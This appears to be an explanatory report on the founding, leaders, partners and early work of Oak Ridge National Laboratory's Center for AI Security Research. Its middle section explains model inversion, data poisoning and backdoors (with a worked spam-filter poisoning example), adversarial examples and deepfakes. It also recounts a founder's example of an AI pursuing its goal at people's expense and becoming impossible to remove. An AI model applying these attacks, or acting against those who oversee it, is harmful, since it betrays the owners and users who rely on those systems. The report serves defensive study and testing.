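# The Founding of Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Center for AI Security Research

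## What Oak Ridge National Laboratory announced in September 2023

Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a US Department of Energy laboratory in Tennessee, announced its Center for AI Security Research (CAISER) in September 2023, probably on the 27th. The laboratory promised "objective scientific analysis" of the vulnerabilities, threats and risks of artificial intelligence, from individual privacy to international security. *ORNL launches new Center for AI Security Research* (Ballard, 2023) reprinted the opening of the announcement for regional business readers, and the website fornl.info (2023) carried a longer copy. Both copies are dated 27 September, but ORNL may have released the original slightly earlier.

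### An energy laboratory with other agencies as clients

The Department of Energy is responsible for 17 national laboratories, 10 of them, including ORNL, through its Office of Science. The department's *Office of Laboratory Policy* classifies the laboratories as federally funded research and development centers. The government pays for such a center and a private organization runs it, to meet a long-term research need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors can meet well. The department can replace the managing contractor without breaking up the laboratory. ORNL's contractor since 2000 has been UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organization.

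ORNL began in 1943 as part of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb. It has since expanded into materials, biology, computing, energy and national security. In *Ten-Year-Plans for the Office of Science National Laboratories*, its planning document for fiscal year 2024, the U.S. Department of Energy puts the laboratory's operating costs for the previous year at $2.58 billion and its staff at 6,467 full-time equivalents.

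Security work is therefore not new for a Department of Energy laboratory of this kind. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the department open its laboratories to outside clients, including other agencies, where no private facility is available and the work does not hinder the department's own mission. The DOE Office of Science's *Strategic Partnership Projects Policy in the Office of Science* requires an outside project to fit or complement the missions of the department and the laboratory, leave existing programs unharmed, avoid direct competition with domestic companies, and create no future burden on the department's resources. The client pays the full cost. The office's *Strategic Partnership Projects (SPP)* justifies such projects on the grounds that the laboratories have expertise and equipment that exist nowhere else in the country, so sharing them spares other agencies from duplicating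 research.

By law, the Department of Homeland Security's missions at the laboratories have equal status with the Department of Energy's, and the DOE Office of Science does not count Homeland Security projects as outside work. This matters a little for CAISER, because ORNL named an Air Force laboratory and a Homeland Security directorate as its federal partners. Any work the Air Force paid for would have to pass the tests above as a partnership project, while Homeland Security's work would have the same status as the Department of Energy's own.

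Outside work is still a small part of what ORNL does. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the laboratory spent $240.7 million in fiscal year 2023, about 9% of its operating costs, on projects for clients other than the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security. It spent another $9.3 million on work for Homeland Security. The Office of Science starts to watch a laboratory more closely as the outside share nears 20%. One concern is a "job-shop mentality", in which a laboratory takes on paying work that adds little to its own abilities. ORNL was far enough below that threshold to take on more outside work, and it could present a center for AI security as an extension of what it already did.

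ORNL's *Turning AI into something we can trust* dates the laboratory's work on AI to at least 1979, when its mathematicians and scientists set up the Oak Ridge Applied Artificial Intelligence Project to find out whether AI could help scientific research. In 2012 the laboratory switched on Titan, one of the first large supercomputers to rely on graphics processing units, the chips that later made modern AI practical. Titan and its successors, Summit and Frontier, each debuted at the top of the world supercomputer ranking. Frontier has 37,632 of these chips. It was the first machine to pass a quintillion calculations per second (a one followed by 18 zeros), and ORNL still called it the fastest in the world in late 2023.

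ORNL did not name its Frontier supercomputer when it announced the center, but the center's web page, *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, describes using Frontier to probe large models with many inputs in parallel. Researchers have to try a great many inputs to find out how a large model fails.

The U.S. Department of Energy assigned the laboratory 24 core capabilities, including cyber and information science, which covered biometrics, data privacy, and the protection of networks and computer-controlled physical equipment. ORNL's facilities included classified high-performance computers and a range for experiments on cyber operations. The laboratory also analyzed data for a Department of Energy center that warns private electric grid operators about possible attackers.

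### Four tasks and four starting domains

ORNL gave CAISER four tasks:

- lead basic and applied research into the vulnerabilities, risks and national security threats that come with AI;
- develop the means to test how robust AI tools and products are, and where they are vulnerable;
- produce strategic reports and scientific studies together with industry and national security partners;
- inform the public, policymakers and the national security community.

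Every developer tests its models, but the center's researchers wanted to test how models behave on inputs that an adversary has prepared. Edmon Begoli, the center's founding director, explained the difference to the Defense Writers Group (2024), a forum in which journalists question national security officials. The usual test of a face recognition model measures how well it recognizes Edmon as Edmon. A model can do very well on that test even if someone has tampered with it so that it takes Edmon for somebody else at a moment of the attacker's choosing. Accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to behavior on an adversary's inputs. Amir Sadovnik, the center's research lead, told the same session that testing "under adversarial conditions" was among the center's main goals, and that its research into attacks was partly meant to show the testers what to look for.

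ORNL offered federal partners greater assurance that the AI tools they adopt would be reliable and withstand attack. The center can find and report flaws, but its tasks give it no authority over AI products. The agency or company concerned decides whether to buy, fix or withdraw a tool.

The center was to begin with four national security domains, which ORNL chose because they matched its existing strengths.

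In *cybersecurity*, AI sorts through the large amounts of data that network defenders collect and separates legitimate software from malicious code. An attacker who gets a malicious program past the AI may steal personal and financial information or, as ORNL notes, lock an organization's files and demand a ransom.

*Biometrics* means identifying people by their bodies, most often by the face. Begoli described flying from Charlotte to London and entering the United Kingdom without anyone checking a passport, because a scanner compared the traveler's face with the passport instead. If someone fooled such a system, it could let a person on a terrorist watchlist through border control.

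*Geospatial intelligence* is information about places and what is happening in them, drawn largely from satellite and aerial images. AI can process these images faster than analysts can. ORNL's *AI for national security* reports that the laboratory's technology has helped assess damage to buildings in Ukraine and Gaza. Sadovnik told the Defense Writers Group that small patches on an object can make image recognition software mistake a tank for a school bus. His example concerned computer vision in general, but it also applies to geospatial intelligence. An analyst who trusted such a result could miss a weapon, and mistaking a school bus for a tank could put civilians in danger.

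*Nuclear nonproliferation* is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It depends on international monitoring and detection, which AI supports. ORNL describes the center's role as evaluating the vulnerabilities of these AI tools. It gives no example of a failure, but presumably a deceived monitoring system could miss a hidden weapons program, and an error could lead to a false accusation against a state.

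### What "AI security" meant

AI security is the study of how people can attack, corrupt or misuse AI systems, and of how to prevent it. The center's leaders consistently used the term to cover two problems. At a conference covered in GovCIO Media's *Energy Lab Officials Highlight Importance of AI Security*, Sadovnik asked how to make sure "that our AI is secure" and how to make sure that people are secure from what AI can do. A poisoned malware filter is an example of the first problem, and a deepfake (synthetic video, audio or images made to pass as real) is an example of the second.

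AI security is easy to confuse with *AI for cyber defense*, which uses AI to protect computers and networks. For example, building a model that detects malware is cyber defense, while working out how malware could fool that model is AI security. The same people often do both, and Begoli has described the center's research on keeping advanced malware from defeating AI-based defenses as "AI for cyber operations research".

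*Alignment*, the other related problem, is making a model pursue the aims its designers intended. Alignment can fail without an attacker. Begoli gave the Defense Writers Group the example of a fairly simple AI that is so good at the one task it was optimized for that it pursues that task at people's expense, and that is part of so many connected systems that nobody can remove it.

The center's two leaders differed somewhat on how far it should go into alignment. Begoli, the director, spoke at length about the claim that AI could end humanity, complained that hardly anyone was examining it systematically, and wanted to "quantify the existential threat". Sadovnik said that the center was not ignoring the issue but added "that's not our main focus", and did not count it as part of the main threat from AI at the time. His description fits ORNL's September announcement better, since the announcement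 mentioned neither alignment nor human extinction, and all four starting domains concern AI systems that an adversary has a reason to attack. Existential risk was a real interest of Begoli's but peripheral to the program.

In December 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published a preliminary draft of guidelines on AI and cybersecurity that divides the subject in a similar way. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defense, and thwarting cyberattacks that use AI. CAISER's "AI security" covers the first and much of the third, and extends beyond cyberattacks to deepfakes and other deception. Alignment is not one of NIST's focus areas.

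ORNL also said that it was launching "the field of AI security research". That is too strong if it means that nobody had worked on the subject. Begoli told the Defense Writers Group that there were 340,000 papers on adversarial AI, and dated the first demonstrated exploits to 2014. The claim is more plausible if "field" means a discipline with its own institutions. Cybersecurity, as Begoli pointed out, has degrees, colleges and centers of excellence, and AI security had nothing comparable.

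### The dates, and what ORNL left out

Work on the center started well before the announcement. In the session of 9 April 2024, Begoli said that "we really started forming the Center the beginning of last year", which means early 2023. That date rests on the director's recollection about a year later, while September is much better documented. ORNL's *AI researchers are challenging the science behind securing AI systems* gives September 2023 as the official launch, and the trade publication Inside Defense also places the founding in that month. The launch thus came perhaps eight months after work began and about a month before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI at the end of October.

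In its announcement, ORNL gave no budget, headcount, list of projects or deadlines. It also did not say whether the Air Force and Homeland Security partners would contribute money, staff or data.

The U.S. Department of Energy's plan for the laboratory lists the center's launch among recent advances in cyber and information science but gives no funding figure for CAISER. It names only the funders of that whole capability, including several Department of Energy offices, the intelligence community, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. The $9.3 million that ORNL spent on Homeland Security work in fiscal year 2023 doesn't reveal the center's funding either, because it covers all such work at the laboratory and the fiscal year ended on 30 September, three days after the date on outside copies of the announcement. ORNL's announcement also doesn't indicate how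 many researchers the center had.

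## Why the laboratory founded the center

The idea for the center came out of a medical project, according to Begoli. Around 2016 and 2017, he worked on a Department of Veterans Affairs program that trained machine learning models on veterans' health records held at ORNL. He told the Defense Writers Group that nobody could properly answer whether the team could share a trained model without exposing the patients, or whether it could trust a model downloaded from elsewhere.

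### The veterans' records

The program, MVP CHAMPION, used a biobank together with electronic health records that Begoli believed covered all 24 million veterans since 1999. Researchers studied suicide prevention (Begoli's subject), cardiovascular disease, and the cancers most common among veterans. A model trained on such records could help other hospitals, but someone with the model might be able to recover the records from it. The team could not rule that out, so it could not share the model.

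Incoming models were just as much of a problem. Begoli said that medical researchers at the time would simply download a model that a medical school had trained to detect some condition and run it on their own patients. The result could affect whether a doctor recommended a veteran for prostate cancer surgery. If someone had tampered with the model, it could pass the usual quality tests and still get such decisions wrong. Begoli did not think then that AI was safe enough for these decisions, but the team was there to protect veterans' data and health, "not to play with things", and the research came later.

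This account is a recollection from about seven years afterward, and ORNL did not mention veterans when it announced the center. An older paper supports part of it. In *What Clinical Trials Can Teach Us*, Begoli, Bridges and colleagues (2021) proposed testing AI-based security tools in stages, much as regulators test vaccines. They said the idea came from their work testing such tools and their experience with AI in biomedicine and drug discovery. Both medicine and cyber defense therefore shaped Begoli's thinking before the center existed.

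### How the attacks work

The founders justified the center mainly by citing four threats: model inversion, data poisoning, adversarial examples and deepfakes. These threats differ most in what the attacker has to control.

NIST now classifies attacks partly on that basis. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft published in November, sorts them by the type of machine learning, the stage in a system's life at which the attack comes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, and NIST (2026) has given attacks on agents their own index. The founders' examples mostly concerned simpler systems that classify inputs, for example as malware or not malware. For those systems, the previous edition (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025) distinguishes three attacker goals: making a system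 unusable, making it give wrong answers, and extracting private information.

*Model inversion* serves the last of these goals. It recovers private training data from a trained model, and the attacker may need only to send the model inputs and read its outputs. For example, if a model predicts a disease from patient records, an attacker who knows most of one patient's record can try to recover a missing detail. The attacker submits many versions of the record that differ only in that detail and looks for the one that gets an unusually confident answer, because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on. The closest category in the NIST taxonomy is data reconstruction. A related attack, membership inference, reveals only that a person's record was in the training data, but if everyone in the data had cancer, this also reveals the person's diagnosis.

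Exporting a model makes this easier, since the recipient can inspect its parameters and query it without limit. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a model can leak information after deployment even if cryptography protected the records during training.

*Data poisoning* means planting false or marked examples in the training data, so the attacker must control some of that data. Sadovnik described a paper on language models trained on websites. An attacker could buy expired websites and fill them with anything, and as little as 0.01% or 0.1% of the training data was enough to cause problems.

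An invented example shows the arithmetic. A spam filter learns from 1,000 good messages and 1,000 bad ones. It is a naive Bayes filter, which counts how often each phrase appears in good and bad messages and treats every phrase as a separate piece of evidence. An attacker plants a rare phrase in 50 of the good messages, and no bad message contains it. The filter uses add-one smoothing: it adds one to each count, so that a phrase missing from one group does not get a probability of zero. Since a message either contains the phrase or doesn't, the total for each group rises by two. The filter estimates that:

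- a good message contains the phrase with probability (50 + 1) / (1,000 + 2) = 51/1,002;
- a bad message contains it with probability (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 2) = 1/1,002.

The phrase therefore shifts the odds toward "good" by a factor of 51. The attacker then sends a spam message whose other contents put the odds that it is bad at 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Adding the phrase changes the odds to 20 to 51, so the probability falls to 20/71, or about 28%, and the filter lets the message through.

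Twenty planted messages, or 1% of the training set, would have been just enough to get this message past a 50% threshold. The attacker doesn't have to mislabel anything, because the planted messages can be harmless and correctly labeled as good. A routine accuracy test would show almost nothing wrong, since messages without the phrase get nearly the same scores as before.

This kind of poisoning is a backdoor. The attacker must control both the training data and the later input, a combination that Vassilev and colleagues found in no other type of attack. In a similar example from Begoli, the attacker adds a phrase to the clean PDFs used to train a malware detector to recognize safe files, and later puts the same phrase into a PDF that carries malware.

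Cruder poisoning lowers the whole model's accuracy, and its owner will usually notice. In 2008, for instance, researchers showed they could ruin a spam filter by training it on spam full of words from legitimate email, so that it began to block real messages.

Begoli also worried that a poisoned model could corrupt the models built from it. Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for their own purpose. Someone else then fine-tunes the result, and so on for perhaps six or seven steps. Corruption in the first model can persist through all of them, so a model built for a harmless civilian use could carry it into a cyber defense system. In April 2024, Hugging Face, a public clearinghouse for models, held more than 500,000 of them, and anyone could contribute one.

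Researchers have designed backdoors that survive when a developer retrains the last few layers of a model on clean data, but defenders also use fine-tuning to remove backdoors they have found. Backdoors are harder to find than to remove. Begoli called it "very, very difficult" to detect poisoning in a finished model, and wanted the government to certify sources of training data much as it inspects food. Sadovnik pointed out that data standards can be too strict, because a cyber defense model that learns only from old, trusted data will miss new attacks. He mentioned two compromises: screening out examples that look odd and giving less weight to data from doubtful sources.

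In an attack using *adversarial examples*, the attacker changes only the input, not the model or its training data. When ORNL announced the center, it gave the example of a stop sign with a few small pieces of black tape on it, which a vehicle's autopilot may fail to recognize even though a person still can.

An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which small changes to an image push the output furthest toward a wrong answer, make those changes, and repeat. Without a copy, the attacker can send the model many variations and watch the results. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 tries. The attacker can also build a substitute model, find an input that fools it, and use that input against the real target. This often works because different models learn similar boundaries between categories. Sadovnik relied on this similarity when a reporter asked how ORNL could study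 systems it had never seen. AI is "pretty much the same everywhere", he answered, so its weaknesses carry over from one model to another. Physical attacks like the taped sign are harder because the changes must work from different distances and angles and in different light.

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the attacks exist only in research settings, but they list some real cases. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks people used to claim unemployment benefits. The methods included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent webpages, researchers found that attackers cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating optimal changes, so their methods were much cruder than those in the research literature. Begoli told ORNL's magazine that human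 traffickers already use altered photographs to fool face scanners, but he gave no example.

*Deepfakes* require no access to the victim's computers. The attacker needs a generative model and some pictures or recordings of the person to imitate, and usually fools a human rather than a computer system. Begoli recalled a fake video from early in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, in which President Zelenskyy appeared to tell troops to surrender. It was badly made, but he thought a grandmother watching it on her phone might believe it. After a colleague made a deepfake of him for $20, Begoli guessed that detecting a good one would cost $100,000 and take months.

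Sadovnik was more cautious about the harm. He asked how much worse AI-written propaganda is than propaganda written by 100 hired people, and whether deepfakes would make people believe false things or stop believing anything. He considered these social questions almost more important than the technical ones, and did not think computer scientists were qualified to answer them.

It is not entirely clear which threat worried the founders most. Inside Defense reported that the most pressing risks they saw were data poisoning of large language models and the exploitation of existing vulnerabilities. In the transcript of the session, however, when Begoli is asked about the biggest issue, he puts deceptive content first and the vulnerabilities of AI models second.

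### Why modern AI is vulnerable

Sadovnik traced the threats to four features of deep learning, the method behind nearly all modern AI. One is its *dependence on data*. Models need so much data that developers often train on material they neither own nor control, which gives attackers a chance to poison it.

Another is *opacity*. A modern model has billions of parameters, and although its builders understand each element, they cannot say how the elements together produce an answer. "I can build it, but I don't know exactly how it's learning," Sadovnik said at the conference GovCIO Media covered. A programmer designing face recognition by hand might measure the distance between the eyes. A neural network finds its own features, so a change that people barely notice may cause it to identify one face as another.

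Sadovnik's other two features concern what AI can do. The first is that models now *generate human-like content*, including computer code, so an attacker might produce malware as well as deepfakes without a skilled person's help. The second is AI's *growing intelligence*. Alignment matters more as systems control more things and make more decisions.

The list is helpful, but opacity explains less than Sadovnik suggested. Researchers had fooled simple linear spam filters by 2004, and the invented filter above is easy to poison even though anyone can read every number in it. The more basic problem is that a model learns whatever patterns predict the right answer in its training data, including patterns an attacker has planted or can imitate. Opacity makes these weaknesses harder to find and repair.

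Begoli went further in the announcement and called AI tools "inherently vulnerable and exploitable". This claim has good support. The widely used machine learning methods lack the mathematical proofs of security that modern cryptography often rests on. Defenses against adversarial examples have a poor record, and one group of researchers got around 13 of them in a single study. The more resilient defenses usually make a model less accurate or take much more computation. NIST (2026) announced in June a mathematical proof, built on Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics, that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems rather than treating their security as finished.

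Testing is therefore a permanent job, which is a reasonable argument for a permanent center. Begoli also wanted to avoid repeating a mistake. Twenty years earlier, he said, everyone had rushed to connect everything to the internet without worrying much that somebody might invent ransomware. Companies and armed forces were now putting AI into everything in the same way.

### The founders on existential risk

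Existential risk was a side interest for the center, but both founders thought it deserved study, and neither wanted to overreact to it. Begoli compared the situation to the years before the atomic bomb, when physicists suspected such a weapon was possible and had to find out. He wanted philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists to join the work, and complained that computer scientists often talk as if they had mastered those subjects.

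He was also suspicious of the alarm. "The scary stuff about AI also makes AI sell better," he said. He thought AI companies naturally focus on what could hurt their profits, while a national laboratory can ask whether AI might hurt the country or humanity. Sadovnik likewise couldn't tell whether language models were truly dangerous or the companies' warnings just made them look more exciting, though he liked to believe the worry was sincere. He said "We're not there yet" about machines turning against people, but he did not want to dismiss the idea.

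Begoli's wish to quantify the threat was reasonable, but he was wrong to suggest that nobody had examined the question seriously. In 2021, for example, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument for an AI catastrophe into six steps and estimated the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%.

### Was anyone else looking?

Begoli made a similar claim about AI security as a whole. Explaining why ORNL formed the center, he said that "nobody is truly systematically looking at" the harms AI can cause or the ways to protect it. This claim is inaccurate, and it was bolder than the announcement's phrase "defining a new field".

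Vassilev and colleagues trace research on attacks against machine learning to 1988. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to generate adversarial examples. Begoli's date for the first exploits, 2014, is therefore late. He also recalled that "maybe two or three" people were thinking about data poisoning in 2017, but researchers had been publishing on it since 2006, and two groups introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks in 2017.

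The work was also systematic. By December 2020 the NCCoE, a cybersecurity center at NIST, had released a draft taxonomy of attacks. A new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023), appeared in March 2023 and was still open for public comment when ORNL announced its center that September. In 2021 Begoli and his coauthors had called adversarial AI an "emerging, fast-growing research area". He did not explain how he had counted the 340,000 papers he mentioned in the April 2024 session. Vassilev and colleagues give a much smaller figure, about 11,000, but it covers fewer years (2021 to July 2024) and only one large preprint server.

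Begoli softened the claim during the same session, saying, "I'm not saying we are the only ones who want to focus on that." He made a better argument when a reporter asked how the laboratory's work differed from that of an AI company, evidently Anthropic, whose name is spelled "Entropik" in the transcript. With so many papers appearing, he said, the biggest challenge was to keep up, and the most important thing was "to replicate and validate". He said that some published attacks are real but others only "semi-work", because the author mainly needed a dissertation. An agency about to rely on an AI tool needs to know which attacks would succeed against it. Companies test their own products and academics tend to do basic research, so Begoli saw a place between them for a laboratory that also understood what government agencies needed.

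The need to check security claims is a strong reason to found a center. Researchers have repeatedly published defenses after testing them only against weak attacks, and stronger attacks have then broken them. Before the center existed, Begoli and colleagues also met a few dozen companies that sold security tools, and found that salesmanship made the technology harder to judge. So they compared tools directly, in one case by running antivirus products on 100,000 files. They noted that no policy required such tools to meet a minimum standard.

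The team proposed four phases of testing. Experts would first examine a tool's design and run only small trials. Controlled laboratory tests, including known attacks on AI, would follow, and then large tests in realistic conditions. Finally, users would deploy the tool under continuous monitoring and withdraw it if it proved vulnerable. The team had experience with the early phases but had not yet completed a pilot in real-world conditions. Its plan was a good argument for independent testing, whether or not AI security was a new field.

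Testing has since become a business as well. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a self-described "field-wide agenda", discloses that several contributors work for a company that sells AI security tests to governments and leading AI developers, and that the paper's recommendations could expand that company's market. A government laboratory has less of this conflict of interest, although ORNL also does security work for paying clients.

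## The center's place in the laboratory, its people, partners and early work

CAISER belonged to two parts of the laboratory. ORNL presented it as an expansion of the AI Initiative, the laboratory-wide research program under Prasanna Balaprakash, ORNL's director of AI programs. Begoli, the center's founding director, also headed the Advanced Intelligent Systems section, which does national security work. Moe Khaleel, the associate laboratory director for National Security Sciences, spoke for the center at its launch alongside Balaprakash.

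### An AI program and a security division

The section's exact place in the laboratory in 2023 has to be inferred. As of July 2025, ORNL's *Staff list* for the Cyber Resilience and Intelligence Division showed Advanced Intelligent Systems as one of the division's two sections and placed the division in Khaleel's National Security Sciences Directorate. The division's fact sheet, *Cyber Resilience and Intelligence*, which ORNL posted in March 2023, lists the two sections as Adversary Intelligence Systems and Resilient Complex Systems. ORNL probably renamed the first before September, when the announcement used the new name. If so, the section was in Khaleel's directorate from the start.

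The security side supplied places to experiment and people who knew the center's subjects. The division already had a cyber range, where researchers used AI and supercomputing to test network defenses, and ORNL credited the range with cutting some analysis from months to hours. It also had an Identity Science Laboratory for research on identifying people. ORNL's *Advanced Intelligent Systems Section*, a page from 2026, lists groups for biometrics, radar and imaging, and emerging cyber technologies. The emerging cyber technologies group works on keeping AI-based cyber defenses robust against attack, which is very close to the center's purpose. ORNL's *Khaleel named associate lab director for national security sciences* places nuclear nonproliferation, another of the center's four starting domains, under Khaleel's wider directorate.

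The AI Initiative supplied general machine learning expertise and a link to the laboratory's scientific computing. Balaprakash pointed to the Frontier supercomputer, which ORNL could use to train large AI models. A security section with a cyber range can test a malware detector, but testing the largest models thoroughly requires a machine like Frontier.

Begoli connected the security division with the AI Initiative, the laboratory's internal AI research program. ORNL's April 2024 profile, *Edmon Begoli*, lists him as the initiative's co-leader, with a focus on safety and security. The center appears to have worked mainly out of the security division, since its director and much of its subject matter came from there. Its tie to the AI Initiative gave it grounds to call on the rest of the laboratory.

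### The first staff and the money

Begoli came to the job from computing. When ORNL interviewed him about a 2019 paper, he was director of Scalable Protected Data Facilities in the computing directorate. He had led the design of the Department of Energy's first platforms for computing on protected data. The center benefited from this work, as Begoli told the Defense Writers Group that its high-security research laboratories were in the same place as the veterans' records.

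Sadovnik, the research lead, was "one of the founders" of the center, according to ORNL's *Dr. Amir Sadovnik*. He had been an assistant professor at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, and has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Cornell. He leads projects on AI risk, adversarial AI and the vulnerabilities of large language models, according to CSIAC's *Amir Sadovnik*, a profile on a Defense Department website. He also helped find partners, organize workshops and teach.

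Begoli and Sadovnik are the only early staff whose roles are well documented, though there were certainly others. The center held a day-long AI summit where its members spoke to 40 researchers and guests, but ORNL did not name the speakers in its report. Begoli told GovCIO Media that competition for people who understand AI was "severe", and that his staff stayed because they could do interesting work they often couldn't do elsewhere.

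The center's budget is unclear. One possible source of money was Laboratory Directed Research and Development, a program through which ORNL charges all its other programs a fee and spends the proceeds on research it chooses. ORNL's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Program*, the catalog record for a report on projects that ended in fiscal year 2024, calls the program a "proving ground for new concepts" and a relatively small part of the research budget. Such a program would suit a new center, but neither the record nor the Department of Energy's plan for the laboratory gives a figure for CAISER.

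By January 2026, ORNL expected the center to win much of its work from outside clients. A job advertisement online by then, *Managing Director for CAISER*, sought someone to lead "business development" in defense, intelligence and homeland security. The laboratory wanted a candidate with a record of securing funding, who would also support proposals and contract negotiations.

### What the partners wanted

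The center launched with two federal partners, the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate and the Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate. The Information Directorate does the Air Force's research on computing, communications and cyber operations. Congress created the Science and Technology Directorate in 2003 to develop, test and evaluate technology for the department and for first responders. It also supports the department's purchasing, so a laboratory that could test AI products suited its needs.

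Both partners spoke in general terms, and neither named a system they wanted tested. Colonel Fred Garcia, director of the Air Force directorate, hoped that someone would be guarding "the back door" while the world rushed to put AI into use. Dimitri Kusnezov, Homeland Security under secretary for science and technology, expected the center to help his department understand the future of AI and deal with "the looming threats together".

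Kusnezov already knew Begoli. In 2019 they and Tanmoy Bhattacharya of Los Alamos National Laboratory published *The need for uncertainty quantification in machine-assisted medical decision making* in Nature Machine Intelligence. Kusnezov became the Department of Energy's deputy under secretary for AI and technology at the beginning of that year, according to HSToday's *Senate Confirms Dimitri Kusnezov as DHS Under Secretary for Science and Technology*. NTI's *Former Staff*, a page from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, confirms that he held the post before he moved to Homeland Security in September 2022.

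Uncertainty quantification means working out how far to trust a model's output. It matters a great deal for nuclear weapons because supercomputer simulations have replaced physical tests, and somebody has to know how wrong they might be. The three authors argued that medical AI needed a similar discipline. In the interview about the paper, Begoli added that many large companies were working on AI but few were spending time on this problem, so the Department of Energy and ORNL could lead. He later made much the same case for CAISER, although the paper was about ordinary error rather than attacks.

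Kusnezov's support was therefore well informed, but he was hardly an outsider. He had spent much of his career at the Department of Energy and had already joined Begoli in arguing for more rigorous checks on AI. The connection may have helped bring in Homeland Security, although there is no direct evidence that it did.

The Air Force's interest became more specific in May 2024, when ORNL and Vanderbilt University announced a partnership at a conference in Nashville. Vanderbilt University's *Tennessee institutions partner to develop dependable AI for national security applications* (2024) lists the partnership's aims as ensuring that military AI works in contested environments, testing it at large scale, and giving decision-makers the confidence to adopt it quickly. Vanderbilt brought experience with machines that combine physical parts and learning software, while ORNL brought CAISER and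 the computing power to train and test very large models.

The partners chose to start with autonomous vehicles for the Air Force. They cited the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that AI can fly. It had recently carried the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, through combat maneuvers against simulated threats without human intervention. Vanderbilt and ORNL were to supply evidence that such systems meet the Defense Department's requirements for Continuous Authorization to Operate, under which a system keeps its security approval through ongoing monitoring rather than occasional reviews. The Information Directorate's chief scientist, Mark Linderman, said the work would help the Air Force field these vehicles "confidently".

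A tester who sets out to give commanders confidence has a reason to find that a system is ready, but the center's value depends on its willingness to say when one is not. The partnership also took the center closer to combat than Begoli had suggested about a month earlier, when a reporter asked him about AI targeting and he answered, "We don't deal with those kinds of things in the energy lab." An autonomous fighter is not necessarily a targeting system, so he did not contradict himself, but the center now advertises secure AI on its ORNL web page for uses that include "real-time battlefield assessments".

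### Early demonstrations

The founders liked to use adversarial examples to show people that attacks on AI work. Sadovnik had T-shirts with what Begoli called "a really cool looking logo" that could confuse face recognition. Begoli said the laboratory had also demonstrated malware that an AI detector classifies as harmless.

Other demonstrations used AI to deceive people. Early in the pandemic, well before the center existed, Begoli's team trained a language model on news articles and had it write one about COVID-19. Begoli said the article was in excellent English and seemed to make sense, but none of it was true. The team then showed that software could easily produce thousands more.

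To make the $20 deepfake, a colleague took a YouTube recording of Begoli talking about a science conference and blended his own face with Begoli's. The person in the video looked somewhat like each of them and spoke in Begoli's voice. The work took 2.5 hours, according to the transcript. *Energy Researchers Aim For Holistic Approach to AI Issues*, GovCIO Media & Research's report on the same session, gives roughly two hours and $10. The transcript is probably more reliable.

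The cost of detection is much less certain. Begoli said "I suspect" before he gave the figure of $100,000, and he did not describe any attempt to detect the video. He reasoned that the old giveaways, such as a crease between the face and the neck, had disappeared, so a detector would have to look for subtle signs like blood flow through the veins. GovCIO Media & Research reported the figure as "more than $100,000", without the hedge. The claim that detection costs 5,000 times as much as forgery therefore compares a guess with an actual expense.

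The demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but the founders gave no success rates and did not name the face recognition systems or malware detectors they had fooled. Their examples came mostly from cybersecurity and biometrics, as did the technical talks at the AI summit. Those talks covered face recognition, ways to influence a language model without access to its workings, and polyglot files, which combine two file types in one and can get past a system's defenses. Neither founder described a demonstration in nuclear nonproliferation.

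Sadovnik admitted another gap when a reporter asked how much of the research covered other languages and countries where people have less experience with digital media. He said the center had not "done enough in that realm".

### Why "AI vulnerability research"

Begoli used the word "red-teaming" because people in cybersecurity already knew it, but he thought "AI vulnerability research" was a better formal term. A red team tries to break a system as an adversary would. The center's researchers wanted to find out first which weaknesses are real. They read about an attack, try to reproduce it, and design experiments that use it against an AI model. Begoli compared this to reliability research. An agency learns more from this work than from a list of successful break-ins, because a weakness the researchers understand may also exist in the next model the agency buys.

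Sadovnik, who led this work, did not think AI red-teaming was "very mature". In practice, he said, it largely meant hiring people to try to break a language model. Testers do this because they cannot predict what the model will do. But people built these models and can look inside them. He therefore thought researchers could study what a model has learned and use algorithms to push it to its limits, which he described as using AI to red-team AI.

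Begoli also warned against concentrating too much on large language models. He expected a new kind of AI architecture within a year or two, which would need new tests. That was a sensible reason to study general methods, but language models remain important, and much of the center's main new tool in 2026 is devoted to them.

The center's method also supported Begoli's case for a laboratory between companies and universities. Because ORNL worked for many agencies, it could, as Sadovnik put it, take lessons from one to another. The center's work still overlapped with that of the companies. Begoli praised Anthropic's work and resources after meeting the company, and he knew that Google had a red-teaming effort too. Sadovnik had attended workshops with AI companies where everyone was still working out best practices. ORNL's clearest advantages were its supercomputer, its secure facilities and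 its government clients.

### The center in 2026

By March 2026 the center's web page described four lines of work. *Security assessment* covers a whole AI system, including its hardware, data suppliers and users, because an attacker may find one of these easier to exploit than the model. The center also does *large-scale testing* on Frontier, conducts *vulnerability research* into new attacks and defenses, and develops *TinyML*, meaning models small enough to run on a microcontroller, the kind of simple chip found in household appliances. It has added drones, vehicles and robots to its original domains, which fits the direction of the Vanderbilt partnership.

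The center has built two tools for testing models. *Lantern* describes the first as an interactive workbench for finding a model's specific adversarial weaknesses before anyone relies on it. Begoli presented this tool at an exposition in Washington while the second, Photon, was still in preparation. In GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*, he explained that human assessments take months, while an agency may need to deploy a system within one month. By then the center's partners also included the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

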